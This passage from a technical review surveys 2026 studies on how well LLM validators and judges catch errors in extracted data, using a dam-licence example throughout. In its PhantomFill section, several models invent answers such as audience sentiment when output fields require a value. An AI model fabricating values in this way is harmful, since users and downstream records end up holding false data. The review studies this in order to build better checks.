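Whether a model leans towards accepting or rejecting may depend on what it does when it finds no decisive evidence, which would fit many of these results. A model judging programming feedback has to find a flaw before it rejects a plausible comment, so it accepts the comment if it finds none. When a model checks a reference from memory, it needs some confirmation to accept it and often rejects the reference without any.

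Extraction can produce both situations, so the same validator could accept too many misplaced numbers, like the dam's 1,200, and also reject too many correct values whose evidence is scattered or needs interpretation.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that models reject answers for lack of confirmation. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and when it broke one, the customer reviews in the prompt always showed the problem. The models caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations but also rejected 39% of the good ones.

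Chen and colleagues then added an account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work. This made the reviewers more suspicious, though the researchers had expected it might make them gullible. With the most detailed accounts, the reviewers rejected 60% of the good recommendations. Across the five models combined, d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so most of the change was in the threshold.

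Qwen3-next-80B did worse than the combined figure suggests. It already caught every bad recommendation, so a stricter prompt could only make it reject more good ones. Its false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, and the published figures imply that its d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. The two Claude Opus models changed much less.

Many false rejections occurred because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. In about 60% of false rejections, the model's stated reason was that it could not match the evidence to a restaurant. Adding the name eliminated this reason. Qwen's false rejection rate fell from 96% to 65% while it still caught every error, which implies that its d' recovered to about 2.0. About half of the remaining false rejections across the five models occurred because no review positively confirmed a requirement.

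For extraction, this suggests labelling each passage with its subject before sending it to the validator. A sentence that gives "a capacity of 1,200 cubic feet per second" is easier to misread on its own than under the heading "Turbines". The label gives the validator information to tell values apart, which an instruction to be careful does not.

### What a change of wording does

Kim and colleagues tested four versions of their prompt on four models. Wording alone changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A prompt can therefore greatly change how much a validator rejects without making it better than other models at validation.

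Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, measured the threshold and discrimination separately. Three open-weight models checked worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models became more lenient when the conversation already contained an example of the same model checking and repairing a different solution. They wrongly flagged correct solutions 3 to 12 percentage points less often than in runs that contained unrelated text of the same length instead.

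The threshold moved towards acceptance in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The estimated d' rose in 13 of them, but no increase was statistically reliable. The test was less sensitive to changes in d', so it may have missed a small improvement. Leniency was useful in this experiment because the models had been rejecting too many correct solutions. A validator that already accepts too much might get worse if it checks and repairs one field after another in the same conversation, although nobody has tested this for extraction.

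Direct instructions had uneven effects. A strongly worded request for leniency lowered false alarms by 14 percentage points for Ministral 14B and by 4 for Qwen 27B, but had no clear effect on Qwen 35B. A request for strictness raised Qwen 35B's false alarms by 12 points, and simply restating the task raised them by 7. Mazaheri and Mazaheri left two Gemma models out of the main analysis because those models barely reacted to any of these instructions.

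A target rejection rate, like those in the hydropower study, sets how many values a validator should reject but not which ones. A change that makes a validator stricter can even make it worse at telling correct values from incorrect ones. When Polak and Morgan moved each follow-up question to a new conversation, GPT-3.5's d' fell from about 2.1 to 1.8.

More computation does not reliably help either. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort, in one of two test setups its programs for checking function calls accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and corrected only three earlier false acceptances. Developers can also change temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found in 168,000 trials with three models that temperature affected both the threshold and discrimination, so changing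 it does not adjust strictness alone.

New evidence can improve a model's discrimination without fixing its lean. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up references in three databases, the share of bad references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Its d', which measures discrimination, improved from about 1.2 to 1.9. False alarms stayed high because the model tended to flag a reference if even one database lacked it, although every database has gaps. A better rule would be to flag a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict with a record.

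Specialised training can produce a strict validator that also discriminates well. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, which gives a d' of about 2.3. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

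### The cost of strictness

If a validator gets no better at telling correct values from errors, it can reject more errors only by also rejecting more correct values. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, illustrated this tradeoff with a simulated model that was wrong 25% of the time when it answered every question. The model then withheld answers with confidence scores below a threshold. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% this way meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

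The simulated scores were well *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of answers scored 60% were correct, and likewise for other scores. Calibrated scores do not always discriminate between correct and wrong answers. If a model gives every answer a score of 60% and is right 60% of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors.

Yona and colleagues measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The simulation had an AUROC of 0.71, and most published methods for factual questions score between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, the same cut in errors would still discard about 28% of the correct answers. The share discarded fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. On the normal-curve model, a d' of 1.07, such as the judges of programming feedback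 had, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78.

The 5% in this simulation is apparently a share of all the questions, including those the model no longer answered. An AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a d' of 0.78, and removing four-fifths of the errors at that d' also removes the same 52% of correct answers. Errors would still make up about 12% of the remaining answers. Making 95% of the remaining answers correct would mean losing many more correct answers.

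The table applies the same model to the earlier extraction example, where 80% of values are correct before validation. It shows the rates at which a validator would reach 95% precision if a prompt could move its threshold freely.

| Discrimination (d') | Correct values accepted (t) | Wrong values accepted (f) | Correct values lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07, as for the programming feedback | 36% | 7.5% | 64% |
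| 1.88, as for the lifestyle relations | 83% | 17% | 17% |
| 2.70, as for ChatExtract with GPT-4 | 97% | 20% | 3% |

Real validators will not follow these curves exactly, and some prompts barely move the threshold. Yona and colleagues also studied answers from memory, whereas an extraction validator can consult the document. Still, the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. A stricter prompt is a reasonable first step for a lenient validator with good discrimination, but a poor one if d' is near 1.

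Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a false value does compared with a missing one. For every 1,000 comments on student programs, replacing the typical judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro would remove about 21 more invalid comments and 113 more valid ones. The switch is worthwhile only if letting through an invalid comment does more than about five times as much harm as losing a valid one.

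## When the document does not contain the answer

A stricter validator might reject the dam's false mean annual flow of 1,200, but the error starts when the extractor fills a field it should leave null. How often that happens depends partly on the answer format. To catch extraction errors, the validator has to judge whether a filled-in value is missing from the document or a blank field should have had a value, and models are much better at one of these tasks than the other.

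### How the answer format affects invention

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models questions whose answers were not in the input and changed only the format of the models' output. The inputs were 40 fictional social-media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted, so any description was invented.

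In the first format, the model answered in a few sentences. In the second, it filled in JSON fields that could each be marked "insufficient evidence" or left null. In the third, every field required a real answer, such as a sentiment from a fixed list. The table gives the share of replies that contained an invented answer.

| Model | Free text | Fields with an escape | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
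| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It almost always admitted in prose that it had no evidence, but always invented an answer when the fields required one. Claude Haiku scored 0% on required fields because it refused to fill them and wrote an explanation instead. Claude Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A pipeline would treat those replies as failed calls, which is inconvenient but safer than storing a false value.

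Usman concludes that a form with required fields causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5 but less so for most of the other models. Nine of the thirteen models invented an answer in at least 82% of their free-text replies, so required fields could not raise that rate much.

Giving models an explicit way to say that the answer is missing is still worthwhile, because it cut GPT-5.5's rate of fabricated answers from 100% to 0%. It did little for most of the nine open-weight models. Gemma 4 26B used the option in 40% of trials, so Usman slightly overstates the result in writing that all nine ignored it.

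To make sure that models could decline to answer, Usman ran a further test on five open-weight models, using software that forces output to fit a schema by blocking any token (a word or part of a word) that would break it. The schema permitted "insufficient evidence" as an answer, but all five models invented a reaction in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never chose "insufficient evidence" for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction, though they chose it 12 times for a less important field, the level of controversy.

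The same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their free-text replies, so they probably failed to detect that the evidence was missing, and an escape option doesn't help a model that hasn't detected the problem. This explanation is simpler than Usman's, which is that the models were unwilling to give up an answer.

Instructions were also unreliable. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut the rate of invented answers in free text from 39% to 4%. In a small test with required fields and ten trials per model, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models. It worked for Phi-4, which went from inventing every answer to returning null in every field.

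The type of field mattered too. In a second set of inputs, 20 customer-support tickets each recorded a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20, choosing from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation. It wrote "no quote available" instead, because a text field accepts a disclaimer. A numeric field doesn't, so a required field for mean annual flow should carry the same risk as a fixed list, although *PhantomFill* had no numeric fields.

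None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customer, not even Sonnet, which had described imaginary crowds in 90% of trials. A model's record on one kind of document may therefore be a poor predictor of its record on another. The tasks also differ from ordinary extraction, since "how did people react?" invites an inference, while "what is the mean annual flow?" only requires copying a number. Models invent far less often on real forms.

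A validator's verdict is often also a required field, with "yes" and "no" as the only options. *PhantomFill* tested only extractors, so it does not show whether this format leads validators to guess. Unlike an extractor that must fill in a value, a validator that finds no support for 1,200 can answer "no" without guessing. It needs a third option when it cannot tell, for example because it was given only part of the licence.

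### Blank fields on real forms

In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) measured how often models leave blank fields blank when extracting data from a difficult document, the handwritten maternity record used in South African clinics. They had nine models extract data from 49 completed forms, with instructions not to infer missing information.

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on blank fields, at 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate, at 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92%, after leading an earlier test on four synthetic forms with 93%.

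Judging from the scores, roughly half of the form's 194 fields were blank, so even GPT-5.4's 6% error rate comes to about six false values per form.

Accuracy on blank fields is only informative alongside accuracy on filled ones. On the synthetic forms, GPT-5 Nano left 89% of blank fields blank but got only 5% of the filled ones right. Blank fields can also inflate an overall score. On the real forms, GPT-5.4 was right on 89% of all date and number fields, but on only 39% of the filled ones.

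Models produced the most false values in the checkboxes for how staff had estimated the delivery date, where they filled essentially every blank. Pather and colleagues think the models mistook the printed layout for a mark. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it told models to write "0" for an empty box in this field and in two others among the four worst. If the answer key recorded those boxes as null, a model that followed the prompt would be scored as hallucinating.

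A benchmark from July 2026 avoids this problem by accepting either "false" or null for certain unticked boxes. It is also called *ExtractBench*, but it comes from Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at the software company LlamaIndex and is unrelated to the benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues. It covers 370 business documents, and it scores blanks differently from the Message Understanding Conference:

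- A correct null earns credit in both precision and recall.
- A value in a field that should be blank lowers both.
- A field missing from the output counts as null.

Under these rules, the dam record with the false 1,200 has a recall of 2/3 instead of 1.0. An extractor that fills every blank can therefore no longer get perfect recall on single-value fields. The drawback, which Chinchor and Sundheim wanted to avoid in 1993, is that an extractor that returns nothing would still score 1/3 on this record and about 50% on a form that is half blank.

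Zhang and colleagues describe filling in blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. Their scores for dense documents range from 54.4% to 95.5%, with LlamaIndex's own product scoring highest, but the scores combine false values in blank fields with all other errors. A team that wants to know how often its extractor fills in blanks still has to count those errors separately.

### A null is a claim about the whole document

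A validator can confirm the minimum flow of 150 by finding one sentence in the licence, which is a presence check. Confirming that the licence gives no mean annual flow is an absence check, and it requires ruling out every sentence. A validator that sees only one chunk can complete the presence check but not the absence check, because it can only establish that the chunk gives no mean annual flow.

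*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay within this limit. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is no if a complete index of titles lacks the phrase, but unknown if the first 20 search results lack it. The main test had 2,500 such pairs. The two versions in each pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in how much the evidence covered.

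When the rule was not explained, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" from inadequate evidence in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%, even though "unknown" was one of the two permitted answers. Explaining the rule lowered the rates to 27%, 13% and 45%.

Having the model check its answer did not consistently help. Qwen's unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 9%, but it withheld a justified "no" in 42% of cases, up from 13%. Gemma's unjustified answers rose from 45% to 52%. Only Haiku improved overall, and the improvement was slight.

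Clear labelling made a much larger difference. In pairs that contrasted a complete list with a partial one, the models got both versions right 95% to 100% of the time when the text stated whether its list was complete and the prompt gave the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They got both right 6% to 15% of the time when only the type of source implied whether the list was complete. A pipeline could apply this by telling the validator that it is reading chunk 7 of 26 and that "not in this chunk" is an acceptable verdict.

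The pipeline then has to combine the verdicts from each chunk, and chunking gives the extractor many chances to invent a value for the same absent field. The hydropower licences averaged 26 chunks each. Suppose an extractor invents a value for an absent field in 6% of chunks, and its errors are independent. The chance that the field stays blank in all 26 chunks is 0.94^26, or 20%, so four in five absent fields would have at least one false value. If a validator removed half of those values, 55% of absent fields would still have at least one. Even an error rate of 1% per chunk, without a validator, would affect 23% of absent fields.

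Real errors probably cluster in a few misleading passages, such as the one about turbine capacity, so the true figures should be lower. But an extractor that looks reliable on single chunks can still invent many answers across a long document.

### Added text and missing text

A model can also be asked to find what an output has left out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

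The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code. In a reversed test, three models had to find lines that the researchers had inserted, and they scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. These models date from early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have found the same gap between additions and omissions.

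Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate one part of a text to another, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for attention to act on. In support, they report that when they marked each gap with "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. But the marker also shows the model where to look, so it would make the task easier under almost any explanation.

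Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones, partly because they were generally more inclined to report additions. Adjusted for false alarms on correct lists, the detection scores were 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions.

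The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft clinical notes from recorded consultations and a second model, or "judge", often checks the result. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes to test these judges. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Fox works at Composo, a company that runs such judges.

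Removing every trace of a fact from a note was hard. Of 126 attempts, 44% failed a check by other models, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the edited note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues then compared eight judge designs, which varied in whether they checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they were asked once or eight times. The main measure was the probability that a judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

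A deployed judge has no error-free version of the same note for comparison, so its performance on single notes matters more. The yes-or-no designs that checked for missing content flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of perfect notes. This gives a d' between 0.2 and 0.3, which is close to guessing.

### Remedies that failed and one that partly worked

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy: a broader instruction, a different answer format, repeated votes, new wording, and a program that rewrote the prompt automatically. None made the judge usable on single notes. The first four each raised the paired score on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. The automatically rewritten prompts showed no gain on notes the program had not seen.

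The closest test of a forced yes-or-no verdict in these sources is a comparison of answer formats. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a 0-to-10 score cut detection of omissions from 10–42% to 1–8%, and false alarms from 7–32% to 1.5–6.5%. The change mostly shifted the judge's threshold and improved discrimination only slightly.

These failures apply to the settings Fox and colleagues used, which gave the judge no room to reason before answering. With a large reasoning allowance, one plain prompt's score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. The choice of model also mattered. A Gemini judge with a plain prompt flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and less than 4% of perfect ones, a result no plain design had produced with the main GPT-family judge.

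Detection improved most when the judge checked the note against a list of facts instead of answering the open question "is anything missing?". Fox and colleagues first had a model list the facts in the consultation without seeing the note. A judge then checked the note for each fact, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. The rewriting program had independently produced a prompt that lists and checks the facts in one call, and this prompt began to work once the model had room to reason.

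| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Perfect notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | not compared here |
| Separate list, one verdict per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| List and check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. At these settings they have almost the same d', about 1.2, so the single call catches more omissions mainly because it flags more readily. The more expensive method has the advantage of naming the missing fact, whereas the single call returns only a score.

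Adding the list to the prompt of a judge that still gave one overall score raised the paired result only from 0.570 to 0.634. A judge that gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 0.786. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an overall score, but it is easy to see when that fact gets its own verdict of "absent".

Checking for omissions also did not replace checking for false content. The separate-list method scored only 0.66 on added or altered facts, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge, because an invented fact does not reduce the number of real facts a note covers.

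On 261 real notes, both methods flagged far more than they had on the test set. The separate list flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission and 22.4% of notes that an earlier review had cleared. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the cleared notes may contain omissions that the review missed, but a threshold chosen on constructed errors did not carry over to real ones.

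### False values and wrong nulls

A false value for the mean annual flow adds content, while a wrong null for the minimum flow omits it. *AbsenceBench* and the omission half of the clinical test deal with omissions, so they are not evidence that validators accept false values because they cannot detect absence.

In the clinical results, judges that could read the whole transcript were fairly good at rejecting added facts, which requires recognising that nothing in the consultation supports them. This counts against the broad claim that validators cannot recognise when information is absent. Yoon and colleagues' claim that models miss blanks in both extraction and validation may hold for small models, but not for validators in general.

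The scores of 0.79 to 0.94 depend on having an error-free version of the same text. On single clinical texts with physician-labelled errors, the best of the eight designs caught only 51% of the errors while flagging 10% of the correct texts. That corresponds to a t of 90% and an f of 49%, although the judge had no source document in this test.

Values that a document would normally contain may be especially hard to reject when they are missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 452 images from which an essential part of an object had been removed. The models correctly reported that the part was not visible 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for people. On the original images, the models were right 94% to nearly 100% of the time. The test used pictures rather than documents, but the errors resemble those of a validator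 that accepts a mean annual flow missing from a dam licence because such licences normally give one.

Many pipelines validate only the values that the extractor returned, so nobody checks the nulls. Wrong nulls in a fixed schema should be easier to catch than the omissions that the clinical judges looked for in free-text notes, because the schema already lists what to look for. A checker can turn "Minimum flow: null" into the question "does the licence set a minimum flow?", which is a presence check. None of these studies measured the difference directly, and the failed two-step prompt in the hydropower study is weak evidence against it, given the likely fault in that experiment.

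A missing record has no such marker. If a licence lists six turbines and the extractor returns five, the output contains no null for the sixth. Missing records are common in long documents. On tables with more than a thousand rows, every general-purpose vision model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored below 10%, mostly because the models stopped early.

Comparing several extractors can help with both problems. When Zhang and colleagues built their answer key for scanned forms, they sent a field for review if most systems returned null but at least one returned a value. The reviewer then had a specific value to check. Comparison cannot help when every system misses the same value.

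Rechecking nulls gives the model another chance to invent a value that the document does not contain. Suppose that 5 of 100 nulls are wrong, and that a second search finds four of the missing values but invents values for 6% of the 95 correct nulls. It would add four correct values and about six false ones. Unless the pipeline tested the new values in some other way, such as by requiring a quotation, the second search would add more errors than it removed.

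## Quotations, schemas and rules as checks on a value

Many pipelines also test extracted values with ordinary programs. These programs don't rely on the extractor's reading of the licence, but they only test what someone has written a rule for. The dam example supplies three wrong values to try on each check: the misplaced 1,200 and the fabricated 830 for the mean annual flow, and the minimum flow converted to 42 cubic metres per second instead of 4.2.

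### Checking the form of the record

A schema check needs only the extracted record, not the document. It tests whether each required field is present and has the right type, and whether the value fits a permitted list, pattern or range. It would catch the word "unknown" in a number field, but all three wrong flows pass because each is a believable positive number.

In *ExtractBench* (February 2026), the gap between format and content was widest for sports results, where 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate was only 12.5%. Six models each processed five short documents, and Ferguson and colleagues scored 12 fields per output. Excluding the three invalid outputs raises the pass rate only to about 14%. In the valid outputs for credit agreements, about 84% of fields passed, so a valid format gave almost no indication of how good the content was.

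The 12.5% figure exaggerates how many individual values were wrong. The sports records consist largely of nested lists of athletes, and a structural mistake can make a whole list count as wrong even when most of its values are right.

Forcing the format did not help either. When Ferguson and colleagues switched on the providers' guaranteed-format modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the schema for résumés. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

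Schema checks can also reject correct values. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) required every identifier to start with a letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but breaks the rule. Of 3,997 attempts by nine models, 1,126 failed the checks, 681 of them because the model had wrapped the record in code fences. Just under half of those 681 passed once a program removed the fences. Verma did not measure whether any of the content was correct.

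### Looking for the value in the document

String matching accepts a value if it occurs in the document. The 830 fails, but the 1,200 passes because it is in the licence. The 42 fails unless the licence happens to contain that number, perhaps as an article number. The correct 4.2 also fails unless the program converts units first.

The check is most useful against numbers that a model recalls from training. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, Sharma (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model extract settings and results from papers about simulated materials. The model sometimes returned 3.64 ångströms, a well-known dimension of one carbon crystal, for papers about other substances. A program that looked for each extracted number in its source paper removed 51 numbers, 16.4% of those it could test.

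Checking that a number appears in the source does not catch a real number entered in the wrong field. For *VERDICT* (2026), Guan, Dong and colleagues built a database of molecules and had a model extract their properties from chemistry articles. Of 235 numbers, 216 appeared word for word in the article, and another 15 appeared there but belonged to a different field. Guan and colleagues count all 231 as traceable, including the 15 in the wrong field.

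Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*. They had two models each summarise a results table, then swapped numbers within each summary to create 30 errors. A program that checked only whether each number occurred in the table missed the swaps, but one that compared each number with its own cell caught them all. That stricter comparison needs a table showing which number belongs where, and the extraction task for a dam licence is to produce such a table.

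String matching works much better on items with nearly unique names, such as legal citations. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, extracted citations from Italian tax judgments and searched the judgment for each one's exact text, standard identifier, or number and year. Experts found that 31 of 264 citations were hallucinated. This check removed 29 of those and only 7 of the 233 genuine ones, so it kept 97% of genuine citations (t) and about 6% of hallucinated ones (f). The two hallucinated citations it missed had a number and year found in the judgment but named the wrong court.

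Twenty of the 31 were supposed legal principles, which the filter also compared with an expert-written list of 182 recognised principles. An extraction pipeline will rarely have such a list. The filter also couldn't test whether a citation was relevant to the legal issue the model had filed it under. After filtering, the experts still found about a quarter of the citations irrelevant to their issue, although most of those did appear in the judgment.

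### Requiring a quotation

A pipeline can require the extractor to return a supporting quotation with each value, as Gero and colleagues did in their evidence step. A program then tests whether the quotation occurs in the document and whether the value occurs in the quotation. The 830 fails because no sentence in the document contains it. The 42 also fails. The correct 4.2 passes if the program redoes the conversion from the quoted 150. In Sharma's check, which allowed for units, 95.3% of 169 numbers followed from their quotations.

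The 1,200 passes both tests because the extractor can quote "the turbines have a total capacity of 1,200 cubic feet per second", a real sentence that contains the number. A person who read the quotation would see the mistake at once, so quotations are worth storing even where the automatic check is weak.

Wu and colleagues encountered a real case of this. Their satellite records state that a response must not exceed 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity), but they give no numerical threshold for aborting a test. The model Qwen-plus returned 65 g as the abort threshold from all five versions of the records. Asking for quotations prevented the error in three versions. In the other two, the value passed the general quotation check because the quoted sentence contained 65 g. The error disappeared only after the team added a rule that this field's quotation must mention aborting.

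A similar rule for the dam would require the quotation for mean annual flow to contain "mean" or "average". It would catch the 1,200, but somebody has to write such a rule for every easily confused field.

Strict quotation rules also discard correct values. Across all versions and both models, the checks blanked 61 fields, and 53 of those had been correct. The checks usually rejected correct values because the model had shortened the quotation or left part of it out. The extractors were right nearly all the time, so there were few errors to find, but losing 53 correct values to remove 8 wrong ones isn't worthwhile unless a person reviews the rejections. The team also finalized the field-specific rules after looking at the errors, so the rules would probably do worse on new records.

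Quotation checks also miss omissions from lists. When Wu and colleagues deleted one of three test directions from an extracted list, the remaining entries still had accurate quotations, and only a comparison with a second model's extraction revealed the omission.

In Sharma's audit, the 4-billion-parameter model had to state whether the paper reported each of 20 parameters, give the value and quote the sentence. A program accepted the quotation if all of it, or any six consecutive words, occurred in the paper. In the final data, 473 of 475 fields marked as reported had matching text. This high match rate was almost guaranteed, because the program had already removed claims without a match.

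An expert's labels for 25 of the papers give a better idea of accuracy. Of the 116 parameters that the model marked as reported, 5 were not in the paper, a precision of 95.7%. This figure measures only whether the paper reports the parameter, not whether the extracted value is right. The model named the correct simulation software in 8 of 10 labelled cases. In another case, it assigned a measurement of a silicon–sulphur compound to pure silicon. The quotation was genuine, and Sharma found the error only by reading the record.

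In 30 cases, the model marked a parameter as reported although the quotation it supplied was a statement that the authors had not reported it. These cases were 5.7% of its claims, which implies about 526 claims, so the figures apparently date from before the program removed unmatched quotations. Sharma lists these cases among the errors that the pipeline intercepts. That is plausible, because a sentence such as "the authors do not specify the cutoff" is usually the model's own and doesn't occur in the paper. But if a dam licence did contain the sentence "mean annual flow is not available", the program would accept it as evidence that the licence reports the flow, because it compares words without considering their meaning.

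### Scoring whether the quotation supports the value

A matching quotation does not establish that the text supports the claim attached to it, as *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) notes about its own quotation check. Another model can judge that. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPASSAGE*, built a pipeline with three steps:

1. A language model extracts each value and copies a passage as evidence.
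2. A program looks for the passage in the document and rejects the value if it finds no close match.
3. A scoring model judges whether the matched passage supports the value.

The program in the second step has to tolerate small differences, because even the best extractors failed an exact match for 5–10% of passages. They corrected scanning errors, left out words and sometimes translated the text. The program therefore finds the most similar stretch of the document and divides the number of matching characters by its length. In one example, 31 of 35 characters matched, giving a score of 0.886, and the pipeline accepted scores of 0.6 or higher. This tolerance is risky for numbers, because a 40-character passage with one changed digit still scores 0.975. A pipeline that matches words loosely should therefore still require numbers to match exactly.

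Barrow and colleagues tested several scorers on values that nine language models had extracted from Canadian refugee decisions. The best scorer was a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It received the passage and a short statement such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17". They trained it on about 40,000 verdicts from a language model and then on 500 human judgements, which took about two hours to collect.

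| Scorer | Unsupported values flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| General text-inference model | 21.0% | 31.9% |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 23.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Small model trained for this task | 85.7% | 92.8% |

The paper's headline claim, that the pipeline reduces hallucinations by up to 85%, comes from the last row. A pipeline that dropped every flagged value would still keep one unsupported value in seven, an f of about 14%. The paper doesn't give the share of test values that were unsupported, which t depends on, but even if it was 30%, t would be about 97%. That is a much better filter than most of the self-validation reported above, and the small scorer costs roughly a two-thousandth as much to run as GPT-4.1.

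A scorer like this can catch the 1,200, because a sentence about turbine capacity doesn't support a claim about the river's mean flow. The refugee decisions contained similar errors, such as "Canada" given as a location based on the words "refugee protection division". But the result depends on how much text the extractor copies. The extraction prompt specified the value plus one or two neighbouring words. For the dam, that might be "of 1,200 cubic feet", which is too little context for the scorer to check the claim. Copying the full sentence and its heading would be safer.

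The evidence comes from one collection of legal documents, and the training labels covered the same types of value as the test. The two untrained scorers flagged fewer than a quarter of the unsupported values, so a new task would probably need new labels. The trained scorer is also given only the passage, so it would accept a figure that a later page of the licence had amended.

### Arithmetic between fields

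Some rules compare fields within a record. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe checks that the lines of an invoice add up to its total and that the invoice date comes before the due date. Another rule checks whether a value appears near its expected label, such as "Total:". They work for FlowX.AI, which sells such a system, and the results in their insurance example are illustrative, not measured.

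A sensible rule for the dam is that the minimum flow should not exceed the mean annual flow. A minimum of 150 is below both 1,200 and 830, so both of the false mean values pass. The conversion error does break the rule, because 1,200 cubic feet per second is about 34 cubic metres per second, which is less than the supposed minimum of 42. The rule cannot show which of the two values is wrong. If the extractor had correctly returned null for the mean annual flow, the 42 would have passed because there would have been nothing to compare it with.

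A different rule could catch the 1,200 by flagging any record in which two fields rely on the same number in the same sentence. Two quantities can occasionally share a number, so a person should review the flagged records before the pipeline deletes any. Rules about sums need the same caution because they raised false alarms on simplified financial statements.

Several checks caught a real unit error in the satellite study. Qwen-plus copied accelerations given in metres per second squared but labelled them g, which made every value 9.81 times too large. The 65 g limit became 637.7 g. Wu and colleagues' unit check accepted the values because g is a valid unit. The checks on physical plausibility, quotations, agreement with a second model, consistency with the measurement files and fit with the later prediction model all rejected them. Without these checks, the analysis would have been completed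 with the wrong values.

The team also inserted 16 errors into values that the analysis used, such as 56 g instead of 65 g, and its standard combination of checks stopped all of them. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the team kept the original quotations and many of the altered values no longer matched them. In real use, an extractor that picks the wrong number usually quotes the sentence containing that number.

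### Retrying after a failed check

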